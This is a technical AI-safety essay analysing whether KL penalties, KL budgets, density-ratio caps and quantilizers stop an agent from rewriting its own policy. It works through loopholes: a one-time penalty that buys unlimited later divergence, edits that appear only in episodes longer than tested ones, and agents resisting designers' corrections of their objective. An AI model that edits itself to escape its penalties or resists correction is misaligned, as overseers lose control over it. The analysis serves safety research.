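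With a frozen reference, most of this can be fixed. If the agent never randomises, the penalty for each later action is the action's surprisal under β, which can be calculated from the history of the episode. If β's probabilities also never fall below some minimum, the surprisals are bounded, and one can rescale reward minus penalty to lie between 0 and 1. The theorem about realistic agents then applies to everything except the penalty for the edit itself. That penalty punishes self-modification, which Everitt and colleagues chose not to do, partly because it would be hard to write a utility function that permitted the useful edits and no others. Adding the penalty makes editing even less attractive. For agents that do randomise, the comparison with an unedited agent that behaves like π′ leads to a similar conclusion without the theorem.

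A moving reference violates a more basic assumption, which Everitt and colleagues call modification-independence. It requires two histories with the same actions in the world and the same observations to have the same utility, whatever edits the agent made to itself along the way. Under a moving reference their utilities can differ, because the same 1,000 steps incur 100 units of penalty if the agent has left itself alone and none if it has made the edit.

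Hibbard's proof then fails where it cancels the utility of a history from both sides of an inequality, which is valid only if the history has the same utility under either policy. With a moving reference, π′ can be strictly better than an unedited policy that takes exactly the same actions, so an agent that changes policy only for a strict improvement will find one.

### Three agents consider the edit

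The distinction between the three agents becomes useful again if we treat the reference as part of the agent's utility function. An edit that moves the reference then changes both the utility function and the policy, and the agents evaluate it differently. The table applies each method to the running example, without discounting. It assumes that the hedonistic agent correctly predicts its later actions. Everitt and colleagues say that an equivalent theorem holds for this variant.

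| Agent | Whose later actions it expects | Policy it compares them with | Expected result of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | The edited policy's | Base policy | −65 units |
| Ignorant | Its present policy's | Base policy | −15 units |
| Hedonistic | The edited policy's | Edited policy | +35 units |

The realistic agent rejects the edit, even though the software would record no penalty for the later steps, because it evaluates those steps against its current reference, β. This reasoning holds only if the agent's objective refers to β itself. If the objective is to stay close to "the current policy", the edit changes which policy that phrase refers to but not the objective. A realistic agent that applied this objective correctly would expect a gain of 35 units and make the edit.

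The ignorant agent expects no benefit from the edit, because it doesn't foresee any change in its behaviour, but it still counts the 15-unit penalty. In the theorem it was indifferent about editing, but the KL penalty gives it a reason not to edit. More exactly, the best policy under the penalty would make the edit as often as β does, once in e^150 opportunities, because the expected rewards with and without the edit are equal. The protection is weaker when the self-modification is a side effect of something useful. The Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock might be taking a shortcut. An ignorant rover would count the reward for arriving early and the surprisal of the route, but not the effect of the damage on its later decisions.

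Ordinary reinforcement learning is probably closest to the hedonistic row. Everitt and colleagues link the incentive for self-modification to agents that, like reinforcement learners, optimise utility as it arrives at each step. Training reinforces whatever led to high recorded totals. Under a moving reference, the recorded total for an episode is 35 units higher with the edit than without it, so training would favour the edit even if the agent didn't know what a reference policy was. A frozen reference makes the total 65 units lower with the edit, but only while the penalty remains in force. An edit that also set λ to zero would remove the later penalties whichever policy the software used for comparison.

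### Limits of realistic foresight

A realistic agent protects its current objective, so it will protect the penalty only if the penalty is part of that objective. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with exploration. Designers often make an agent try actions that currently seem inferior, so that it doesn't settle on a wrong model of the world. Because this usually lowers expected utility, a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. If designers apply a KL penalty from outside to an agent whose objective is only reward, the agent has a comparable reason to remove the penalty.

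In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if, when it can build a successor or rewrite its own code, it will only build one that thinks similarly in that respect. His example of an agent without this property is a satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected utility is good enough. It may approve of building a maximiser because it expects the maximiser's results to be good enough too. Under a moving reference, an agent with a KL penalty can be unstable in the same way. It accepts the penalty for one unusual action and hands control to a successor that has no reason to stay near β.

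Building β into the agent's own objective avoids this, but it also gives the agent a reason to stop its designers from replacing β if they later produce a better base policy. Everitt and colleagues warn that realistic agents resist changes to their utility functions, including corrections by their designers.

The theorem about realistic agents also requires perfect optimisation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examine what happens when an agent falls slightly short of it. If the agent optimises perfectly but has somewhat inaccurate beliefs, goals or discounting, the ability to edit itself adds nothing to the worst-case loss. If the agent's choices can fall short of the best by a small amount ε, the worst-case loss grows exponentially. After t steps of possible self-modification it is the smaller of

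ε / γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ),

where the second expression is the most that the agent could ever lose. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss reaches its maximum of 10 by the 67th step.

The growth comes from discounting, which makes a loss of ε/γ at the next step count as only ε today. An agent that tolerates errors of size ε can therefore install a successor whose errors are slightly larger when they occur, and that successor can do the same. Tětek and colleagues stress that this is a worst case and that their results don't imply that every such agent will deteriorate this badly.

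Their model assumes that self-modification itself neither adds to nor subtracts from utility, which is no longer true under a KL penalty. An agent whose choices fall short of the best one by at most ε won't make an edit that brings no benefit and has a penalty above ε. A penalty of 15 units would therefore block such edits for any agent with ε below 15. The penalty depends on context, however. If a user's request cuts the penalty for the same edit from 15 units to 1.5, an agent with an ε of 2 could make the edit by mistake. Under a moving reference, an edit that changes nothing else can still bring a benefit by ending the later penalties, so the agent may make it without any error.

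## How much can a single payment buy?

With a moving reference, the agent pays for the edit once and its later steps add nothing to the penalty. What the payment buys therefore depends on how long the agent runs afterwards. Let S be the surprisal of the edit, T the number of later steps, and g the extra reward that each of those steps earns because of the edit. The agent gains from editing when

T × g > λ × S.

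In the running example, λ × S is 15 units and g is 0.05 units, so the edit breaks even after 300 steps.

The same inequality gives the least likely edit the agent would still accept. Each further step raises the acceptable surprisal by g/λ, which is half a nat here, so every ten further steps allow another 5-nat token.

| Steps after the edit | Highest surprisal worth paying for | Base probability of such an edit | Length at 5 nats per token |
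|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 nats | 2 × 10^−22 | 10 tokens |
| 300 | 150 nats | 7 × 10^−66 | 30 tokens |
| 1,000 | 500 nats | about 10^−217 | 100 tokens |
| 10,000 | 5,000 nats | about 10^−2171 | 1,000 tokens |

An agent with 1,000 steps left would accept an edit with a base probability of e^−500. With 10,000 steps left, it would accept an edit containing 1,000 tokens of code that are very unlikely under β, which is enough for a substantial program.

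The agent incurs the same KL penalty whenever it edits itself, but later edits benefit fewer steps. In a 1,000-step episode, the agent does best to edit immediately, and it has no reason to edit when fewer than 300 steps remain.

### Why a fixed price loses force

For ordinary actions, episode length makes little difference to the balance between reward and penalty, because both recur at every step. A self-edit under a moving reference is penalized only once, but its reward recurs. The 15-unit penalty averages 0.015 units per step over 1,000 steps and 0.000015 over a million.

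Designers could compensate by raising λ as the episode gets longer. To deter the edit in the running example, λ must exceed T × g/S, which is 0.33 for 1,000 steps and 3.3 for 10,000. But the same coefficient applies to everything else the agent does. The file agent, for example, would delete duplicates at once only 13% of the time at λ = 3.3, compared with 23% at λ = 1 and 10% under the base policy. A penalty strong enough to deter the edit over 10,000 steps would leave the agent close to the base policy on ordinary decisions, including those where the reward function is right. Cohen and colleagues found much the same difficulty in a setting without self-edits.

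Discounting can stop the gains from growing without limit. If the agent multiplies later rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay, and the first gain arrives one step after the edit, an endless run of gains is worth g × γ/(1 − γ). The edit is then worthwhile only if

g × γ/(1 − γ) > λ × S.

With γ = 0.99, the gains in the running example never add up to more than 4.95 units, so the agent rejects the edit however long it expects to run. With γ = 0.999, they approach 49.95 units, and the edit breaks even after 357 steps, compared with 300 without discounting. The edit can break even only if γ is above 300/301, or about 0.9967.

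Discounting thus limits the surprisal that the agent will accept in a single action to about 50 nats at γ = 0.99 and 500 nats at γ = 0.999. But this limit is a side effect of discounting, and it loosens when designers want the agent to plan further ahead. Planning over tens of thousands of steps requires a γ of perhaps 0.9999, which raises the limit to about 5,000 nats.

### From break-even to a probability

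The break-even condition treats the edit as all or nothing, whereas the best policy under a KL penalty gives it a probability. If we take Lambert's formula for that policy, with long-term value as the reward, and divide the probability of editing by the probability of carrying on, the rescaling cancels. Taking logarithms then gives

log-odds of editing = base log-odds of editing + (gain in value)/λ.

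The log-odds of an event are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that it happens and the probability that it doesn't. They are zero for an even chance. The gain in value here is the value of editing minus the value of carrying on without editing, before subtracting the penalty for the edit itself.

In the running example, the base policy almost never edits itself, with log-odds of −150. The gain of 50 units adds 50/0.1 = 500, so the penalised agent's log-odds are +350. The probability that it does not edit itself is e^−350, or about 10^−152.

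Each additional step adds half a nat to the log-odds, so the probability of an edit rises from near 0 to near 1 within a few dozen steps. The agent edits 0.7% of the time with 290 steps left, 50% with 300, and 99.3% with 310. A designer who tests the agent in 250-step episodes would almost certainly see no edits, since the probability there is about 10^−11, and would learn nothing about what the agent does in longer episodes.

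These figures assume a single opportunity to edit. If the policy can edit at any step, waiting one step loses 0.05 units of reward. That lowers the log-odds by half a nat, so the best policy is about 1.65 times as likely to make the edit at one step as at the next. It makes the edit at the first step about 39% of the time and within the first ten steps more than 99% of the time.

### Budgets that hold only on average

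A KL budget limits the average KL across episodes, and no amount of reward can raise it. An agent with a budget of 20 nats can't make the 150-nat edit with certainty, but it can make the edit in some episodes and behave like β in the rest.

Suppose it edits with probability p. Because β's own probability of editing is negligible, the divergence is

KL = 150p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

At p = 0.136, the three terms are 20.4, −0.27 and −0.13, which add up to 20.0 nats. An agent that uses its entire budget on this one decision can therefore make the edit in about one in seven episodes. Its expected gain over 1,000 steps is 0.136 × 50, or 6.8 units.

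*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the same calculation for a language model that imitates its base model most of the time and produces one rare output a fraction α of the time. When α is small but much larger than the output's base probability q, the divergence is approximately α ln(α/q). The paper applies this to a token sequence that an automated search for high reward-model scores had found. The sequence had a surprisal of about 1,340 nats, nearly nine times that of the edit in the running example, yet producing it 1% of the time would give a divergence of only 13.35 nats.

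In that case, the divergence would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Kwa and colleagues note that the same divergence could raise it far more if the model favoured its better ordinary answers. A self-edit can also gain much more reward for the same divergence, because its value grows with every step that follows.

In the same paper, Kwa and colleagues show how far this can go when rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that for any target average reward, some policy reaches it with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The policy produces outputs with reward x about 1/x of the time. As x grows, the surprisal of these outputs grows more slowly than x, so the divergence shrinks while the average reward stays high.

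Making the episode longer has the same effect for a simpler reason: the self-edit's surprisal doesn't grow. Over a million steps, the edit in the running example gains the agent 50,000 units. By making it once in 1,000 episodes, the agent could gain an average of 50 units per episode with a divergence of 0.14 nats. Any budget small enough to prevent this would leave the agent no useful freedom.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that when rewards are light-tailed, limiting KL limits the average reward, and the two reward models they tested seemed to have light tails. But they scored only single pieces of text of at most 1,024 tokens, so their tests don't cover reward that accumulates over a long run after a single self-modification.

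Even the stricter, worst-case divergence that Cohen and colleagues use leaves this loophole open, because it still averages over the agent's own choices, including whether to edit.

Lambert describes a controller that adjusts λ to hit a target divergence. In the running example, the best policy diverges by 20 nats when λ is about 0.3375. If training found the new best policy after each update, raising λ by the controller's maximum of 2% would cut the probability of editing from 13.6% to 0.9%, and lowering it by 2% would raise the probability to 76%. The controller could therefore keep the average divergence near its target only by alternating between agents that rarely edit and agents that usually do.

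### A limit on every outcome

A density-ratio cap closes the loophole because it applies to each outcome separately. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare the two kinds of limit in a different setting. To guarantee that a model trained on copyrighted text seldom reproduces it, they limit how far the model may diverge from a "safe" model trained without that text.

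They consider both the ordinary KL divergence and its maximum version, which uses the largest log-ratio of probabilities instead of the average. If the largest log-ratio is k nats, no output is more than e^k times as likely as under the safe model. The same bound holds for any event, such as producing a close copy of a poem, because the event's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the outputs in it. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) returned to this definition of copyright protection and used the maximum version.

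With β in place of the safe model, a cap of e^20 limits the edit's probability to e^20 × e^−150 = e^−130, or about 3 × 10^−57. A KL budget of 20 nats allows a probability of up to 13.6%. The table gives the highest probability of the 150-nat edit under each rule, assuming the agent otherwise follows β.

| Limit K | KL budget of K nats | Density-ratio cap of e^K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.7% | 2 × 10^−65 |
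| 10 nats | 6.8% | 2 × 10^−61 |
| 20 nats | 13.6% | 3 × 10^−57 |
| 50 nats | 33.8% | 4 × 10^−44 |
| 100 nats | 67.1% | 2 × 10^−22 |
| 150 nats | 100% | 100% |

Under the KL budget, the edit's probability is a little more than K/150, so halving the budget roughly halves the probability. Under the cap, lowering the limit by one nat divides the probability by e, and the edit is practically impossible unless the limit is close to the edit's full surprisal.

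Vyas and colleagues prove that an ordinary KL limit gives a similar guarantee if the log-ratio nearly always stays close to its average. Otherwise the bound includes an extra term, the probability that the log-ratio falls outside the expected range. For the agent that edits 13.6% of the time, the log-ratio is 148 nats when it edits and −0.15 nats when it doesn't. The average is 20 nats, but no episode comes near it. If the expected range is just wide enough to include the episodes without an edit, the extra term is 0.136, so the bound allows the agent to edit as often as it does.

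Carey proves that a quantilizer, by construction, can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the base policy. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer could raise the probability of the edit from e^−150 to at most 10 × e^−150. Making the edit every time would require q = e^−150.

Either limit must also leave room for ordinary work. An unedited agent that loses 0.02 units a step to the penalty at λ = 0.1 diverges from β by 0.2 nats a step, or 200 nats over 1,000 steps. To allow this, designers must set K at about 200, and then neither rule prevents the edit, which needs only 150. A cap on the whole episode therefore protects against a self-edit only if the agent's legitimate departures from β total fewer nats than the edit.

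### Handing out the budget in small amounts

Designers can also divide the budget among the steps. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026) does this to stop language models from copying protected books. It combines a capable model that may have memorised copyrighted text with a safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, and it limits the total KL divergence from the safe model. Each token gets an equal share of the budget, plus whatever earlier tokens left unused. In tests on long passages, the method removed up to 75% of the measurable difference in copying between the capable model and the safe one.

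The system deducts divergence along the text that the model is actually writing, so budget left over from one episode can't be used in another. This matters a lot for the edit in the running example if the agent writes it as 30 separate tokens. A budget of 20 nats over 1,000 tokens provides 0.02 nats per token. At the start of the episode, when the edit is most valuable, the agent has no unused budget to draw on and can raise the probability of each required token only from 0.67% to about 2.9%. Its chance of writing all 30 is about e^−106.

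If the agent saves its KL budget until the end, it can raise the probability of each token in the edit to about 24%. Its chance of completing the edit is then about 4 × 10^−19, and few steps remain in which to benefit from it. Under the average budget, by contrast, the agent starts the edit 13.6% of the time and then always finishes it, using about 145 nats on the rest of the edit.

The protection disappears if the software treats the edit as a single action. An agent with 20 unused nats could use them all on one decision and make the edit with probability 0.136, because KL averages over the options at a single step too. The total divergence is the same either way, but the effect of a rule that limits each step in turn depends on how the designers define a step. He and colleagues show that their guarantee also holds for the maximum version of the divergence. This restores the protection,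 since the edit can't become more than e^20 times as likely however the designers divide it into steps.

### What 27 bytes can specify

The edit's surprisal of 216 bits can also be read as a program length of 27 bytes. The 500 nats the agent would accept over 1,000 steps come to about 90 bytes, and a 20-nat budget comes to less than 4 bytes. These are tiny amounts compared with ordinary software, which may suggest that an agent under such limits can't do much.

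In the GreaterWrong post *Quantilizer ≡ Optimizer with a Bounded Amount of Output* (2021), itaibn0 is more pessimistic about quantilizers, claiming that a quantilizer with fraction q performs about as well as a perfect optimiser limited to strategies of up to log2(1/q) bits. For q = e^−150, the limit is 216 bits. The equivalence holds only up to a constant number of bits, and the argument for it has to work in both directions.

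The quantilizer does at least as well. Suppose the base policy produces any given n-bit strategy, including the best one, about once in 2^n attempts. A quantilizer that keeps only the best 2^−n of what the base policy does must then choose that strategy or others at least as good.

For the other direction, a pseudo-random number generator (a short program whose output looks random but is the same on every run) can draw a fixed list of strategies from the base policy. About one entry in 2^n belongs to the best 2^−n fraction of strategies, so the first such entry probably appears within a small multiple of 2^n places. The optimiser can specify that entry with about n bits for its position in the list, plus a fixed number of bits for the generator and the instruction to use it.

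Itaibn0 added that MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and had generally found this unsatisfactory. If a quantilizer amounts to the same restriction, it has the same weaknesses, so itaibn0 judged the idea a failure.

The replies were mostly about the base policy. One commenter objected that a quantilizer is safe or capable only relative to the distribution it starts from, and asked whether the argument assumed a uniform one. Itaibn0 answered that it assumed only that about one random strategy in 2^n carries out a given n-bit strategy. This could happen, for instance, if some random strategies began by typing those n bits into another computer and then shut the agent down, so that the rest of the strategy didn't matter.

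Another reply compared two coffee-making robots. If the base policy sends random signals to the motors, the robot nearly always ends up twitching on the floor, and q must be tiny for it to do anything useful. If the base policy instead imitates people who steer the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.25, which applies only 2 bits of selection, can succeed every time. The commenter accepted that this is technically equivalent to a superintelligent system that sends 2 bits to an imitator of humans, but pointed out that the two designs work differently inside, so they may also differ in how likely they are to attack their own hardware.

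The equivalence seems sound under itaibn0's assumption, but it doesn't imply that every quantilizer is dangerous, because the same number of bits can select actions that make a good cup of coffee under one base policy and actions that write a hostile program under another. The assumption about short strategies is also much more plausible for a base policy that can type into a computer than for one that can only move a joystick.

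A self-editing agent is close to the case that itaibn0 had in mind, because its edit is text that a computer will run. Twenty-seven bytes can hold a short file name, a changed setting or a command to start an existing program, but not a large program. A neural network with a billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 gigabytes, about 74 million times as much space. Twenty-seven bytes also can't specify a long, arbitrary sequence of later actions. An edit would need 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, to specify 1,000 unrelated choices between two equally likely options.

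But the edited policy doesn't need a list of its later actions, because it can compute them from what it observes. Cohen and colleagues describe a policy that comes close to the highest possible reward. Besides a description of what the policy should maximise, they count only a small amount of code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. That code would probably not fit into 27 bytes if the agent had to write it from scratch, but if a search program is already installed, the agent needs only enough bits to find it and give it a goal. In the running example, this is how 150 nats of text can lead to behaviour that diverges from the original β by 1,000 nats.

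The penalty limits the agent's choice of edits. Since β's probabilities can't add up to more than one, at most e^150 different edits, about 10^65, can have a surprisal of 150 nats or less, and at most e^20, about 485 million, can have a surprisal of 20 nats or less. Which policies those edits install depends on the software within the agent's reach. A designer who adds a powerful program to the agent's computer may therefore bring a much larger change in behaviour within the budget, without changing λ or the budget itself.

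## Does the one-time price still give a safety guarantee?

Under a moving reference, a single penalty covers a thousand steps of unfamiliar behaviour. There is a serious argument that this penalty still protects the designers. β can also edit itself, though it rarely does. If those rare edits do little harm on average, an agent that makes the same edit every time can be worse than β only by a limited factor. The reasoning is sound, and the theory of quantilizers contains a more general version of it, but it is hard to find out how much harm β's rare edits do.

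### When the base policy edits itself

Call it the base process when β chooses the actions until it installs another policy, which then takes over. Everitt and colleagues' realistic measure describes this kind of process. Suppose β opens one episode in a million with a certain edit, after which the edited policy π′ chooses every action. An agent that always opens with that edit and then follows π′ behaves like the base process conditioned on opening with the edit. It produces the same edited episodes in the same relative proportions, and no others.

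Let the cost of an episode be any measure of harm that is never negative, and let p be β's probability of making the edit. The average cost of the base process then has two parts:

base cost = p × (average cost with the edit) + (1 − p) × (average cost without it).

The second part can't be negative, so the first can't exceed the total:

average cost with the edit ≤ base cost / p.

If p is one in a million and the base cost is one in a billion, an agent that always edits has an expected cost of at most one in a thousand. When a disaster has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, these costs are the probabilities of a disaster. No published source seems to apply this argument to the price of a self-edit, but it uses only the definition of an average.

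Episode length doesn't appear in the bound. A fixed price deters less as episodes get longer, but the factor 1/p stays the same, because the base cost already includes whatever π′ does after β's own edits, for as long as it runs.

The table gives the highest chance of disaster the base process can have for the bound to guarantee at most one disaster in 1,000 edited episodes.

| Edit | Surprisal | Base probability | Highest chance of disaster in the base process |
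|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-a-million edit | 13.8 nats | 10^−6 | 10^−9 |
| Running example, at a user's request | 15 nats | 3 × 10^−7 | 3 × 10^−10 |
| 8-token command | 40 nats | 4 × 10^−18 | 4 × 10^−21 |
| Running example | 150 nats | 7 × 10^−66 | 7 × 10^−69 |

When the base process rarely makes an edit, the KL penalty for that edit is large. This makes the agent less willing to edit, but it also weakens the guarantee about what happens if it edits anyway. For the guarantee to be useful for the 150-nat edit, the base process would have to be safer than anyone could establish for any real system.

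The p in the bound is also β's probability of editing in the situation where the agent edits. If β nearly always waits for a user's request and a set of passed tests, and edits without them only once in 100 million opportunities, an agent that skips both steps can have an expected cost of up to one in ten, even with a base cost of one in a billion. Other departures from β raise the bound further. If the agent that makes the one-in-a-million edit also deletes its first duplicate file at once, which β does 10% of the time, the bound rises from one in a thousand to one in a hundred.

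### Taylor's cost constraint

An agent that always makes the edit is an extreme quantilizer. If the edit has a higher expected reward than any other opening action, it makes up the entire top one-in-a-million fraction of β's opening actions, so a quantilizer with q = 10^−6 always chooses it.

Taylor's theorem applies to agents whose expected cost is at most 1/q times β's for every non-negative cost function. Because the bound covers all such functions, the designers don't have to know which one describes the harm they care about. According to MIRI's announcement, the quantilizer meets this bound, and no other agent that meets it achieves a higher expected utility.

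The proof is short. Choose any action a, and let the cost be 1/β(a) for that action and zero for the rest. β's expected cost is then exactly 1 and the agent's is π(a)/β(a), so the requirement becomes

π(a) ≤ β(a)/q.

This is the density-ratio cap. Conversely, an agent that obeys the cap for every action meets the requirement for every cost function, because its expected cost is a sum over actions and no term grows by more than a factor of 1/q. The agent gets the most utility under the cap by quantilizing, which means giving the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until it has assigned all the probability.

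Carey states the guarantee in terms of demonstrations. The agent's true performance is the reward its designers wrote down plus a hidden part they left out. Demonstrations are "k-adequate" if the hidden part lowers the demonstrators' performance by at most k on average. If the hidden part is never positive, a q-quantilizer loses at most k/q to it. But an agent that takes an action the demonstrators never took can lose an unlimited amount.

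The condition that the hidden part is never positive does a lot of work. Carey also treats a hidden part that can be as high as some number c, and the largest possible loss then becomes

k/q + c × (1 − q)/q.

With q at one in a million and k at one in a billion, the loss is at most 0.001 when c is zero and 1,000 when c is 0.001. The larger loss can occur if every ordinary episode brings a hidden benefit of 0.001 and every edited one a hidden loss of 1,000. The benefits then offset the losses almost exactly, leaving an average loss of one in a billion. The 1/p bound therefore holds only if the base cost measures harm without subtracting the good that β does elsewhere. Carey proves that if the hidden part has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the demonstrators keeps any guarantee.

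The guarantee also depends on applying q once to the whole episode. MIRI's announcement warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose the agent in the running example could write the edit's 216 bits through 216 choices, each between two options to which β assigns equal probability. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 at each choice can at most double the probability of either option, but that is enough to raise it from 1/2 to 1. The agent can therefore write the whole edit every time, about 10^65 times as often as β does.

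### What a KL budget guarantees

A KL budget limits rare events too, though much more loosely. Let b be the probability of some event under the base process and a its probability under the agent. Grouping all episodes into those with the event and those without it can't increase the divergence. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of how language models learn from their own solutions to mathematics problems, uses this step to find the least divergence that a given rise in the rate of correct answers requires. For a budget of C nats it gives

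C ≥ a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)].

The terms that involve only a, namely a ln a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a), are never below −ln 2. The remaining term with 1 − b is never negative. Dropping it leaves C ≥ a ln(1/b) − ln 2, or

a ≤ (C + ln 2) / ln(1/b).

*Notes on Hydrodynamic Limits and Related Topics* (2026), a text on the mathematics of large particle systems, contains a slightly tighter version with ln(1 + 1/b) in the denominator.

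For a disaster with a base probability of one in a billion, ln(1/b) is 20.7. A budget of 13.8 nats, just enough to make the one-in-a-million edit every time, therefore allows the disaster in up to 70.0% of episodes. Solving the first inequality numerically gives 69.6%, so this bound is only slightly too high.

Other measures of divergence fall between the KL budget and the cap. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, study a family of measures that has KL as a limiting case. One member is the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average squared difference between the density ratio and 1 under the base process. They recount an earlier result that, under a given limit of this kind, the highest probability an event can reach depends only on its base probability, so it can be calculated by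 considering only whether the event happens or not. Each limit in the table is just large enough for an agent to make the one-in-a-million edit every time.

| Limit | Highest probability of a one-in-a-billion disaster |
|---|---|
| Density-ratio cap of one million | 0.1% |
| Chi-squared budget of about 500,000 | 3.2% |
| KL budget of 13.8 nats | 69.6% |

The policy behind the last figure causes the disaster directly in 69.6% of episodes and behaves like β in the others. Its KL divergence from β is 13.8 nats, the same as that of the agent that always edits, for which the chance of disaster is at most 0.1%. The agent that always edits never makes any episode more than a million times as likely as β does, while the other policy makes its disaster about 700 million times as likely. The editing agent's safety therefore comes from this limit on how much more likely it can make any episode, not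 from the size of its KL divergence.

Tightening the budget doesn't help much. With a budget of 20 nats, this bound guarantees that the probability of a disaster stays below 1% only if its probability under the base policy is below about 10^−899. With a density-ratio cap of e^20, a base probability of 2 × 10^−11 would be low enough.

A KL budget also limits only the probability of a disaster, not its severity. Suppose an event does a million units of harm and has probability 10^−15 under the base policy, so it adds a billionth of a unit to that policy's expected harm. With a budget of one nat, the agent can cause the event in 3.3% of episodes, which raises the expected harm to 33,000 units. Kwa and colleagues find a milder failure of the same kind. When errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the base model.

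### Gillen's argument from bounded error

All these bounds apply to an agent that has already made the edit. Separate research on whether a cautious agent would want to stay cautious reaches nearly the same condition.

The post *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* begins with a standard objection to quantilizers. An agent that maximises an ordinary utility function has a reason to randomise between actions only if they are all optimal. If it sometimes takes an inferior action, it can do better by rewriting itself to stop. The post responds by giving the agent a set of possible utility functions and having it choose the policy that does best under the worst of them. If the set contains every function that differs from the stated one by a small average amount under the base distribution, quantilizing is the best response. Picking one action with certainty would be risky, because the error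 might be concentrated on that action.

The post proves that such an agent never expects to do better by rewriting itself to pursue another goal, if it updates its set of functions in a particular way as it learns. Awkwardly, this update depends on what the agent would have done in situations that never arose.

Jeremy Gillen, who has written about similar "soft" optimisers, replied that most of the difficulty was hidden in the assumption about average error. Write U for the stated utility, V for the true one and ε for the limit on their average difference under the base distribution:

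E_β [ |U − V| ] ≤ ε.

Gillen argued that, given this bound, an ordinary quantilizer is already reflectively stable. By this he meant only that an agent with a safeguard against exploiting errors in its utility function almost never follows a plan that gets around the safeguard, for instance by building another agent without it. Suppose the quantilizer chooses a whole policy at the start, and some policy has a high stated utility but builds an optimiser that does badly by the true utility. That policy's error is large. If its probability under β were also large, the average error would exceed ε. The policy must therefore be very rare under β, so the quantilizer will rarely choose it.

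If an edit has base probability p and its true utility is L below its stated utility, it adds p × L to the average error. Since the average error is at most ε, L is at most ε/p. For example, if ε is one in a billion and p is one in a million, L is at most 0.001. This is the conditioning bound with the error in the reward in place of the cost. Similarly, a q-quantilizer's average error is at most ε/q.

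Gillen's argument shows slightly less than his definition requires. It shows that a quantilizer rarely makes edits that are very harmful by the true utility, but the quantilizer may still replace itself with a maximiser if β does so fairly often and the results are tolerable.

For an agent that acts many times, Gillen proposed drawing each action from the quantilizer's distribution over whole policies, given the actions so far. Another participant in the thread asked whether quantilizing again at each step would be equivalent, and found the question difficult. The edit spelled out in 216 choices suggests that the two methods are not equivalent.

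The same participant raised a more damaging doubt, that the base distribution might itself consist of actions that turn the agent into something other than a quantilizer. No choice of q would then keep the agent a quantilizer. Gillen had the same reaction and said that assuming the bound seemed wrong.

The two then found that they had different base distributions in mind. The participant was thinking of what people do through a particular user interface. People aren't quantilizers and can't rewrite themselves as an AI could, so an edit that removes the quantilizing would almost never appear in a record of their actions, but building a successor agent might. If people built quantilizers and plain optimisers equally often, the participant saw no reason why a quantilizer would prefer to build another quantilizer.

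Gillen had a much broader distribution in mind, because he thought one that admits only familiar behaviour would restrict the agent's abilities too much. He wrote that with a broad distribution, simple rules for assigning probability don't clearly separate policies that create optimisers from other policies, and that those that create optimisers make up most of the highest-scoring region. He proposed dealing with this by drawing explicit boundaries around unfamiliar situations.

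### Would a quantilizer rewrite itself?

*Mild optimization*, a reference page about agents that do a task well enough and then stop, gives a more hopeful account of quantilizers. Its key idea is that a quantilizer "isn't just as happy to rewrite itself as a maximizer".

The claim holds for moderate values of q but fails for small ones. Suppose that one in a million of the policies β might follow builds a maximiser, and that all of these score higher than every other policy. A quantilizer with q = 1% then builds a maximiser once in 10,000 choices. At q = 0.001% it does so once in ten, and at q = 0.0001% or below it always does. Gillen's worry about the highest-scoring region concerns the same progression.

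β's habits matter as much as q. MIRI's announcement states the condition openly: a quantilizer avoids delegating to a maximiser if it considers the act "bizarre", which depends on the base distribution. An agent whose base policy imitates programmers may start other programs many times a day. If one opening action in 100 hands the work to an optimiser, a quantilizer with q = 1% can do so every time. Its expected cost is still at most 100 times β's, but it no longer quantilizes its later decisions.

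A KL penalty provides little of this protection. In the running example with a moving reference, the agent makes the edit almost every time, so it meets the cost constraint only with q = e^−150, which puts no useful limit on harm.

Designers could use a quantilizer instead, but building one with a small q is hard. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests sampling from a model trained to imitate the base distribution, conditioned on a high score. Finding one sample in the best millionth takes about a million attempts on average. The post concludes that quantilizing takes a lot of computation for the advantage it brings, and that whatever makes a quantilizer more powerful than the underlying model also makes it more dangerous. In a comment thread at Forethought, someone proposing risk-averse AI, a related design, thought that training a quantilizer was still an open problem.

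### Evidence about what follows an edit

The 1/p bound divides the base cost by p, and the base cost includes whatever happens after β's own edits. Suppose the designers have watched β for a long time, found its ordinary behaviour harmless, and worked out from its probabilities that it edits itself once in a million episodes, but they know nothing about what π′ does next. If a disaster has a cost of 1, the edited episodes might add up to one in a million to the base cost. Dividing by p, which is also one in a million, cancels the rarity of the edit and gives 1, so the bound permits a disaster every time.

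To show that the base process's risk of disaster is only one in a billion, the designers must show that π′ causes a disaster in no more than one episode in a thousand, which is what they hoped to conclude from the bound. The argument adds something only if they have evidence about the whole base process that already covers its rare edits.

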